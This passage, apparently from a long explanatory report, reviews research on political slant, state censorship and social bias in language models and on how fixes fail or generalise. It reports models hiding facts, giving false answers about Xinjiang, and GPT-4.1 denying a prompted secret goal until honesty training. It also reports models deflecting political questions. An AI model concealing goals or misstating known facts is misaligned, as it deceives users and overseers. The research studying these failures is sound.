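These results mean that a good score in English is weak evidence that a fix works in Thai or Arabic. A single correction for each language wouldn't work, because almost all of the language effect depends on the topic. In the same language, a model may lean one way on democracy and the other way on gender.

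Training in English could still help in other languages. Ceron and colleagues cite Weeber and colleagues, who found that steering a model's political lean in one language also affected its positions in others. But an equal shift in every language leaves the differences between them in place. If a model's neutral point on a topic is 0.3 in English and −0.2 in Thai, a correction that lowers both by 0.3 brings English to 0 but moves Thai further away, to −0.5.

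A developer could directly train a model by rewarding it for keeping the same neutral point whichever language the user writes in. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether this would work. The training would also have to allow for legitimate differences, since an article about public transport for Brazilian readers should discuss different institutions from one for Chinese readers.

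## Censored topics and national slant in Chinese and Western models

American developers publish tests to show that their models don't take sides, while Chinese developers work under rules that require a model's output to conform to state ideology. Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen family, often withhold or misstate facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Because these facts are public, researchers can count how many of them a model states correctly after a fix. Chinese and Western models can also favour some countries over others, which is harder to notice and measure.

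### Refusal, omission and falsehood

A model can censor a topic without refusing to answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material that Chinese authorities have suppressed. They then compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers.

Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. On another 72 (11.1%), R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither problem occurred on 20 comparison topics, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires. Counting only refusals would have missed most of the censorship the audit found. Keyword matching is still crude, because it can't detect an answer that names an event but misdescribes it.

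To see what R1's answers left out, the team gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and had V3 write the answers. Words such as "objective", "government" and "transparency" often appeared in V3's versions but not in R1's. This comparison probably misses some omissions, because V3 censors too. In *R1dacted* (2025), V3 censored 13.4% of 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored.

Some answers to questions on censored topics are false. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 how government policy had affected Uyghur traditions in Xinjiang. It usually replied that the government had always protected them, but it occasionally answered truthfully, so it had the relevant knowledge.

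Slanted answers may be replacing refusals. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked successive Qwen models 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four. Qwen3.5-9B, from February 2026, refused none, but an automated judge gave its answers the worst possible score for repeating the Communist Party's position. The models' answers about comparable Western events, such as the Kent State shootings, scored as neutral.

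Sixteen questions are very few, and Frank's own data show that small prompt sets can give misleading results. In a wider comparison of how models treated Chinese and Western topics, the gap for Moonshot's Kimi K2 shrank from 88 percentage points to 9 when the number of prompts rose from 8 to 32. With the larger set, 29 of 38 models treated the two kinds of topic about equally, including the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese models also differ from one another. GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered 88% of the sensitive questions in Chinese accurately, while Qwen2.5 answered 94% with party framing.

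Two larger studies support the point about refusals. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports state-aligned framing in 16.0% of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of those to English prompts, although refusals were slightly rarer in Chinese. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), models deflected in 23% of answers to political questions in Chinese and 2% in English.

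A refusal doesn't prove censorship, since a model may avoid politics in general. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) distinguishes censorship from general avoidance by comparing how often models comply with requests based on 50 factual claims critical of China and with requests based on harmless political claims. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the requests critical of China and 70% of the harmless ones, which suggests general caution about politics. Models from two Chinese developers had low compliance rates, partly because of political censorship.

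Some censorship happens outside the model. DeepSeek's official app has filters on the company's servers that can interrupt or overwrite an answer (*Six misconceptions about large language models*, 2026). People who download the weights avoid those filters but still get the behavior the model learned in training. Fine-tuning can change that behavior but not the filters.

### Country preferences before and after post-training

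In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven open base models with the chat models their developers had made from them, to find out when a model starts to favour a country. Four of the model families came from Chinese companies and three from Western ones. Each model read short accounts of incidents between two countries and had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. In one account, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down. One government blames a navigation error, and the other calls the incursion deliberate.

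The design removes several causes of a false preference. Each type of incident has versions with the roles reversed, and the researchers averaged results over both orders of the country names. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably, because a model that really favours China should then pick the other country. The main results use the 31 of 79 scenarios in which most combinations of model and language passed this check.

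The score is the log-odds of choosing China:

score = ln(probability of choosing China ÷ probability of choosing the other country)

A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. These are the results in English for the Chinese-made families:

| Family | Developer | Base model | Chat model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
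| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base model was close to neutral, but its chat model chose China at odds of about 18 to 1, a probability of 95%. All three Western families (Mistral, Llama and Gemma) moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven families, all but Yi, therefore shifted in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's home country or region.

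Qwen's preference was about as strong for incidents such as border clashes and trade disputes as for more sensitive disputes over sovereignty or nuclear programmes. Qwen also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, "Zhaodong", and disfavoured one with an English-sounding name, "Bretherland". Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible lowered its score on the "more justifiably" question from 3.09 to 1.37, which still showed a clear preference.

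### How strong is the evidence?

Six out of seven is fairly weak evidence. If each family were equally likely to shift either way, at least six would shift toward their developer's side 6.25% of the time (8 of 128 possible outcomes). Counting equally lopsided results in the opposite direction doubles this to 12.5%, well above the usual 5% threshold. A test that also used the size of the shifts was significant (*p* = 0.032), but it too covered only seven families.

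The direction count also makes the results look more uniform than they are. GLM counts as a shift towards China, but post-training only removed most of its preference against China. Its base model behaved so differently from the others that it may already have had some instruction training. Of the four Chinese chat models, only Qwen clearly favours China. The Western families count as matching their developers only because they moved away from China. Mistral, which is French, scored −1.46 on favouring France when prompted in English and +0.45 when prompted in French.

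The answer format also limits what these scores show. Mistral's chat model gave the two permitted answers only 9% of its probability in English, so its score describes a small part of what it might have written. Qwen's preference score fell from 2.91 to 0.84 when the model had to explain itself in a sentence or two before choosing. Over 60 such answers, it chose China almost exactly as often as the other country. A user who asks Qwen for an opinion may therefore see much less bias than the score of 2.91 suggests.

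All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, so the results don't show how censorship on those subjects arises.

The most important doubt concerns the base models. A neutral score could mean that the model has no preference, or that it has one that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. Bladon and Bent accept that they can't rule this out, so their paper's title is too strong.

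### Evidence that pretraining matters

Other studies trace political attitudes to pretraining text. As the previous section described, Ceron and colleagues found that the political positions of Olmo 3's base model already closely tracked its pretraining data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that governments influence models through the news media they control. The researchers found material from Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training data. According to the summary in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), further pretraining on this material made models more favourable to the Chinese government, which is causal evidence, whereas Ceron and colleagues reported correlations.

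In audits from 2023 and 2024, Waight and colleagues also found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more positively when the question is in Chinese. Messing, a co-author, later reported that newer models complete state media phrases from memory at substantially higher rates. A model can memorize a slogan without promoting it in its answers, but state media text is evidently still in the training data.

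*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models, including the American ones, were more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English. American developers have no obvious reason to train for this deliberately, so Chinese-language training text is a more likely cause. However, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's slant on Taiwan was worse in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what we would expect from the training text alone. The paper gives deliberate training aimed at foreign readers as one possible explanation, but calls this speculative.

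Bladon and Bent's own data provide some evidence that pretraining affects country preferences. All seven of their base models became more favourable to China when the scenarios were in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If pretraining had no effect, they shouldn't all have moved the same way. The chat models' shifts varied much more and were not reliably larger. The translation may explain part of the base models' shift, though, because Claude produced the Chinese scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

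### How both accounts can be true

The two sets of results conflict less than the titles suggest, because the studies tested different things. Ceron and colleagues tested views on policies such as free childcare, and none of their three model families was Chinese. Waight and colleagues studied attitudes to governments, and Bladon and Bent asked which of two countries had behaved better in an invented incident. A model could get its views on childcare from web text and its preference for China from later training.

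Both stages could also contribute to a single preference, with pretraining supplying the opinions and post-training determining which ones the assistant normally expresses. A base model trained on both Chinese state newspapers and American ones learns to continue text from either. An account of an invented air incident doesn't clearly belong to either source, so the two tendencies may roughly cancel out and give a neutral score. Post-training then teaches the model to answer as a particular assistant, whose views may be closer to one set of newspapers. Tam's results on American politics fit this account, since the base model wrote in partisan voices that the chat model avoided.

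This explanation still needs a direct test. Bladon and Bent propose measuring country preferences at every stage of a model whose developer releases the intermediate checkpoints. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measures stereotypes this way in the small OLMo 2 1B model. The model's nationality stereotype score was 0.565 after SFT, 0.579 after preference training and 0.569 after the last reinforcement learning checkpoint. The later stages hardly changed the score, but a comparison that starts after SFT can't show the effect of SFT itself.

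Since checkpoints show only when a preference becomes visible, a swap like the one Itzhak and colleagues used for cognitive biases would be more decisive. Researchers could prepare two base models that differ only in how much Chinese state media they read, then give each of them two kinds of post-training, one with answers from Qwen and one with answers from a Western model. The four resulting chat models would separate the explanations:

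- If the models with Qwen's answers favour China whichever base they started from, post-training is the main cause.
- If the models that read more state media favour China whichever answers they learned from, pretraining is the main cause.
- If only the model with both favours China, the preference depends on the two stages together.

If post-training is the main cause, a developer could replace a few thousand answers instead of filtering trillions of words and retraining the model.

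### Recovering suppressed facts with general honesty training

Since Qwen3 sometimes answers truthfully about censored subjects, it should be possible to make it do so more often without teaching it new facts. To test this, Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics. They asked Qwen3-32B each question five times and kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and the other 90 for the final test.

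To get the correct answers, the researchers sampled 20 GPT-4.1-mini responses to each question and split them into separate facts. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared at least three times and that Gemini 3 Flash confirmed. For a question about how people in China remember Tiananmen, the facts included candles and the Goddess of Democracy, a statue the protesters built. American models supplied and checked every fact, so the list may leave out facts that Western sources rarely cover. The list still works well for measuring whether a remedy recovers well-documented events.

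The main remedy was a general method that used training conversations unrelated to censored topics. The conversations began with instructions that sometimes told the assistant to deceive the user. After the assistant's first answer, the user asked whether it had been fully honest and unbiased, and the researchers trained the model on a truthful reply. Qwen3-32B generated the conversations, so they couldn't pass on facts from a Western model.

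The researchers then asked each test question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it. Training raised the share of facts recovered by Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of their two models, from 26% to 73%. That is about 700 more of the 1,500 facts, all of which must already have been in the model. The gain was smaller for Qwen3-32B. A person who asks only once will get fewer facts than the pooled figure implies.

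Several changes to the prompt worked well too, including on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. Some seemed to work more by disrupting the censorship than by encouraging honesty, since filling the prompt with unrelated conversations also helped. No technique removed all the false answers.

### When ordinary chat data looks like honesty training

A result like this is easy to misinterpret, as a control experiment shows. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen models on Alpaca, a standard set of everyday instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. The models became markedly more truthful about censored subjects, even though nothing in Alpaca is designed to teach honesty.

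One possible explanation was that any further training weakens the censorship, and another was that learning to follow instructions makes a model more honest. The researchers kept Alpaca's questions but had the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 write new answers. Training on this version produced no improvement, so neither further training alone nor practice at following instructions was enough. The original answers seem to have passed on something of the Western model that wrote them, even though they were about everyday tasks.

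Nobody would have noticed the effect by reading individual examples, as with the sycophancy that OLMo 3 picked up from Qwen's preference pairs. The size of the effect is uncertain because the Alpaca comparison used only the ten tuning questions.

Honesty data written by Qwen generally worked better than similar data written by Claude, so Western authorship of the data can't explain why the honesty training worked.

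### Training on the censored topics themselves

Perplexity, an American AI search company, took the targeted approach in February 2025 when it released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with further training to remove the censorship. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and the company used the list to build a classifier that recognizes such questions in several languages, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. The classifier helped assemble about 40,000 multilingual training prompts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

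Perplexity's information page for *R1 1776* describes a test of the model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, graded by people and language models. It also reports that R1 1776 did as well as the original model on mathematics and reasoning, so the company saw no sign of lost ability. Because the test covered the same kind of subject as the training, it is a good check of the intended fix but gives little evidence about whether the fix extends to other subjects.

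In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, independent researchers Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) reported a problem that this test had missed. They searched for subjects that the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 would refuse, both at normal precision and in an 8-bit version. Storing each weight in 8 bits, a form of quantization, makes a model cheaper to run but rounds its weights slightly. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, sometimes with DeepSeek's stock refusal, while the normal version refused none of them.

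A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service had also been running the quantized model, although the company had tested the full-precision one. Perplexity fixed this by 8 April 2025.

Nobody had trained the model to censor again, and rounding the weights adds no information about Tiananmen Square. Most likely, Perplexity's training had changed the weights just enough to favour an answer over a refusal, and the rounding undid part of that change. If so, the old behaviour had remained in the network, as it did in the models that stopped saying "I don't know" after fine-tuning. A general method could fail in the same way, and Rager and colleagues rightly conclude that developers should test the exact version they deploy.

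Perplexity's results can't be compared directly with those for honesty training, because the models, questions and scoring all differed. Perplexity needed a list of topics and correct answers, so a subject that the experts forgot may have remained censored. Honesty training needed neither, but it left many facts unrecovered and can only recover those the model has already learned. Researchers could compare the methods fairly by applying each to a copy of the same Qwen model and testing both copies on topics that Perplexity's list left out.

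### Whether admitting mistakes spreads to other kinds of honesty

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) also tested general honesty training in *Spilling the Beans*, using even simpler examples. They wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, making 770 examples. In each example, the assistant answers, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both the answer and the honest reply, so it learned to make occasional mistakes and then admit them.

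The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal in its instructions. In one, it had to book travel for conference visitors using only American Airlines, even though this cost far more. The instructions told it to keep the goal confidential. Afterwards, they asked it whether it had been pursuing a hidden objective.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and almost never confessed when there was no secret goal. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret goals admitted with the share of confessions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. The effect of training on short factual questions had carried over to tasks with up to 150 turns.

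Two variations help explain why. In the first, the model saw the wrong answers but was trained only on the admissions. It then confessed far less on two of the four tasks and revealed no details on any of them. Training a model to admit errors it wouldn't make itself apparently teaches it little about its own behavior.

The second variation used very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. When the researchers trained it to call that answer false, the wider honesty mostly disappeared. When they trained it to call the answer true, in line with what it seemed to believe, much of the honesty returned. The wider honesty therefore came from teaching the model to report what it believed, even when the belief was wrong. For anyone who writes honesty data, this means that correcting a model's sincere errors differs from teaching it not to hide what it knows.

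The training made the model more likely to disclose its secret goals but no less likely to pursue them. It also made the model follow the system prompt less often when a user's request conflicted with it (61% of the time, down from 72%). Because the model had to disobey an instruction in order to confess, some of the confessions may reflect a weaker tendency to follow instructions. Li and colleagues also note that a goal acquired in training might be harder to get a model to reveal than one written in the prompt. Casademunt and colleagues' results are encouraging on this point, because Qwen's habit of hiding facts about Xinjiang came from its training, not from a prompt.

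## Gender and racial bias that remains after correction

Perplexity's model passed the company's tests, but rounding its weights brought back some of the old refusals. Researchers had found a similar problem with stereotypes years earlier, in much simpler systems. A correction can keep a bias from showing up on the measure developers use to detect it, while the bias remains elsewhere in the model.

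### Removing a gender direction from word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from which words appear near each other in text. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the differences between vectors often capture relationships. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same arithmetic on an embedding of Google News text, starting from "computer programmer" instead of "king", gives "homemaker".

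To correct this, they combined the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", into one gender direction, *g*. The gender score of a word *w* is its projection on that direction, *w · g*, and the correction subtracts it:

new *w* = *w* − (*w · g*)*g*, rescaled to length 1

They applied this only to words that should be neutral, so "queen" stayed female. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that "babysit" was equally close to both.

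Vectors in this embedding have 300 numbers each. The vectors in the invented example below have three, and the first is the gender score, where positive means female.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.77, 0.22) | (0, 0.96, 0.28) |
| captain | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

All three gender scores are now zero. But the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" (the dot product of their vectors) has only fallen from 0.97 to 0.96, while the similarity between "receptionist" and "captain" is just 0.28. Anyone who knows that "nurse" used to lean female can still guess that "receptionist" did too.

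The correction appeared to work on the real embedding. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 "she–he" analogies to be stereotyped before the correction and 6% afterward, and the embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that bias could also link neutral words. For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. The correction weakened such links in their examples, but they had no reliable way to measure them overall.

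Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured the gender bias left in word embeddings after correction. They took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words in the original embedding, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. A clustering program split the corrected vectors into two groups without gender labels, and the groups matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A classifier trained on the corrected vectors of 1,000 words predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A different correction, which confined gender to one number during training so that users could drop it, did worse on this test, with the classifier reaching 96.5% accuracy.

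Some of the associations that Gonen and Goldberg recovered were not stereotypes. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they would be neighbours anyway because both relate to mathematics. The test words were also the most strongly gendered in the vocabulary. Even so, the correction had set the gender score to zero by construction, so a score of zero did not show that the bias had gone. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé-sorting program could still learn to favour men from the words that remain grouped together.

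### Judging speakers by their dialect

Developers correct modern assistants, which don't use a fixed vector for each word, mostly through post-training. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether that training changes how a model judges people when nobody mentions race. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standardized American English. One begins "I be so happy" and its translation begins "I am so happy". They gave 12 models one text at a time and measured which adjectives, jobs and court verdicts each model connected with the writer. Tests on unrelated tweets in the two dialects gave similar results.

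GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, three older families of models, associated the African American texts with "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Across all the models, the associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded from Americans since 1933. The models tended to match these writers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor. In hypothetical trials where the tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used the standard form. They sentenced 27.7% of murderers in the first group to death, compared with 22.8% in the second. Courts do not decide cases on a tweet alone, so these figures show a prejudice but do not predict its size in practice. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text showed that a general dislike of nonstandard writing could not adequately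 explain the results.

The researchers studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor, GPT-3.5. They rated how favourable each model's top adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the model was told | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The person is African American | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only a text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Overt stereotypes improved sharply, while the change in covert stereotypes was too small to distinguish from chance. Hofmann and colleagues correctly say that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert prejudice, but the gap grew because the overt stereotypes improved. The comparison involves only two models, which may also differ in other ways.

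They attribute the prejudice to web text and say that developers filter and train only against the kind they know about. Common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. In that sense, the training was a targeted fix that covered only explicit mentions of race. Post-training may also add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often rate texts in African American English lower than they should, and that the dialect makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

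Making the models larger didn't help either. Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice, but they showed more covert prejudice.

### Passing an explicit test and failing an indirect one

GPT-4 did very well on the bias tests that developers normally use. When a question described two people but didn't give enough information to tell which one had done something wrong, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) then tried a method adapted from the Implicit Association Test, a psychology test that measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. Many people who sincerely support equality are still faster at the stereotyped pairings.

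A language model has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two labels after each. The score adds the share of each label's words that fit the stereotype and subtracts 1. In one example, GPT-4 gave "girl" to seven school subjects, five of them in the humanities, and "boy" to seven others, five of them in science or mathematics:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

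A score of 0 means the answers show no bias, and 1 means they all follow the stereotype. When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 assigned "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Eight models showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

The perfect score is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because "black" has negative meanings in English unrelated to people. The bias was smaller when the labels were African or Arab names, and it disappeared for Asian and Hispanic names. The format also doesn't let the model answer that neither label fits.

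In a second test, on decision-making, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then had to recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It tended to give the White candidate the executive post. Comparing two people seems to matter. The preprint of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), also reports answers to questions about one person at a time. GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, and 100% of the time that she should study humanities. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a consistent one, as it does in tests of political slant. But employers do have to choose between candidates, so a slight preference can still keep someone from getting a job.

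### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on models from late 2024 and 2025, using the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. They ran each test 50 times with step-by-step reasoning before the answer and 50 times without it.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
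|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, the bias remained in every model family. Reasoning cut it by about two-thirds in the OpenAI and Claude models and made no significant difference in Gemini or Llama. Claude and Gemini give the cleanest comparisons, because the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI they had to compare two models, and for Llama they only added an instruction to think step by step.

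A further experiment suggests why reasoning helps. Some neutral words carry an emotional tone from the words they often appear with, as "cause" does from phrases about damage and illness. Reasoning didn't weaken these associations, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. It most reduced the link between race and guilt, a widely recognized stereotype, and had almost no effect on associations with skin tone and body weight, where words such as "light" and "thin" have many other uses. The models may be recognizing a stereotype and avoiding it, in which case the association remains and can still affect answers they give without reasoning.

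Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) give a related explanation for the original results in *Aligned but Blind*. They found that models trained to avoid bias often fail to represent race internally, and that this increases implicit bias. If a model represents "black" in a word list only as a colour, its training against racism doesn't affect its response.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of matched tweets on a scale, and dialect bias was stronger when a model saw both versions of a tweet together. A developer who tests one text at a time could therefore underestimate the bias.

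### Anti-bias instructions in a realistic hiring test

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared two corrections on the same hiring task. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They then used the model to screen each candidate for an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. One explicitly ruled out both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them.

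These instructions seemed to work in the simple version, which followed earlier studies. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The second correction edited the model's activations while it processed the prompt.

The first three columns of figures below give the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. The last column gives the edit's effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

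| Model | Simple test | With Meta's details | With details and edit | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.5 | +2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | +10.3 | +0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.5 | +3.8 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Adding a few paragraphs about Meta to the prompt produced racial gaps of more than 10 points in two models, even though the prompt still contained instructions against bias. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin.

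Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding mostly removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed, and none of its reasoning mentioned race or gender. Given the same résumé under two names, it accepted "Tamika Williams" for long experience and leadership, and rejected "Todd Baker" partly for lacking experience at modern technology companies.

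### Editing race and gender inside the model

The internal edit is a descendant of the 2016 correction to word embeddings. Karvonen and Marks found a direction *u* for race and another for gender much as Yang and colleagues found one for sycophancy, by subtracting average activations. Theirs came from short machine-written scenarios about people of different races and genders. The midpoint between two groups along their direction is *b*. At every layer, and for every token, the edit changes the activations *v* to

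new *v* = *v* − (*v · u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose the average is 4 for one group and 2 for the other, so *b* is 3. If one candidate's name produces a value of 3.8 and another's produces 2.1, the edit subtracts 0.8 from the first and adds 0.9 to the second, so both end up at 3. Setting the value to zero, the method Bolukbasi and colleagues used, severely impaired the Gemma-3 models, perhaps because their activations are unusually large.

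The edit passed a fair held-out test. The researchers found the directions using synthetic scenarios and applied them to real résumés with company details. They removed names and signalled race only through membership of an alumni group from one of two historically Black or two mostly White colleges. None of the synthetic scenarios had been designed around colleges. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral favoured candidates from the Black colleges by about 7.6 points. Afterwards, they favoured candidates from the mostly White colleges by 2.1 and 1.0 points.

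Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias, averaged over four instructions, was always below 2.5%. Under one instruction, however, the edit increased Gemma-3 12B's preference for women from 3.6 to 5.4 points.

The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate in the realistic test rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain the whole increase here. Before the edit, the model accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates, so raising the lower rate to match the higher one would have given 59% overall. The edit made the model more lenient towards everyone, which would matter to an employer with a fixed number of interview slots. In the simple test, where there was little bias to correct, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

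An employer who uses a commercial model through its developer's interface can't change the model's activations, so only the developer could apply the edit. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, roughly halved racial bias in two small models but generalized poorly to new prompts. The success of Karvonen and Marks's edit therefore doesn't show that internal edits are reliable in general.

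### Does a remaining association matter?

Some remaining associations are harmless or even useful. Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a model with no implicit bias, because it might be unable to recognize stereotypes. Karvonen and Marks likewise left general knowledge in place, such as the fact that people associate nurses with caregiving, and aimed only to stop race and gender from affecting decisions. If every decision were fair, a link between "nurse" and "receptionist" would hardly matter to a job applicant.

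It is hard to know that every decision a model makes is fair. The models in the hiring study made fair decisions until they were given a description of the employer. A biased association can serve as a warning in such cases if it predicts what a model will do, and there is some evidence that it does. In Bai and colleagues' preprint, the odds of GPT-4 making a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high at maximum bias on the word test as at no bias. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its answers on the word test may have influenced its decisions.

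The hiring results weaken the case further. Stereotyped associations would suggest worse treatment of Black candidates, but the models favoured them. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused this, but deleting it left the gap about the same. Training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but they tested no base models, so they can't distinguish that from an effect of pretraining. Either way, removing the old stereotype might not have prevented this bias. Realistic decisions are a better test than word associations, which are mainly useful for choosing which decisions to examine.

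It is also unclear whether the internal edit is a general method. It worked across different employers, instructions and ways of signalling race, a much wider range than the anti-bias instructions covered, but someone first had to choose race and gender as targets and collect examples of each. The study covered only Black and White candidates and men and women. It did not test age or disability, and a developer would need new examples for each. Developers also can't collect examples of biases that don't exist yet, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new ones as they make decisions and learn from the results.

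The activation edit might still reduce some biases that nobody named. Hofmann and colleagues' tweets would be a good test, since dialect signals race without a name or a college. If the edited model still convicted more speakers of African American English, the direction learned from the scenarios would not capture much of what the model associates with race. Researchers should also check whether a classifier can recover a candidate's race from the edited activations, as Gonen and Goldberg did for gender. Karvonen and Marks measured only the decisions, so another change to the prompt might bring the gap back.

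## Narrow training that spreads: OpenAI's goblins and emergent misalignment

Most of the corrections in the earlier cases had narrower effects than their developers wanted, but training can also affect much more of a model's behavior than intended. In 2026 OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant for one optional personality in ChatGPT, and researchers have found harmful habits that spread from equally narrow training.

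### How the goblins spread

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins first became clear after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so the company checked for verbal tics. It found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

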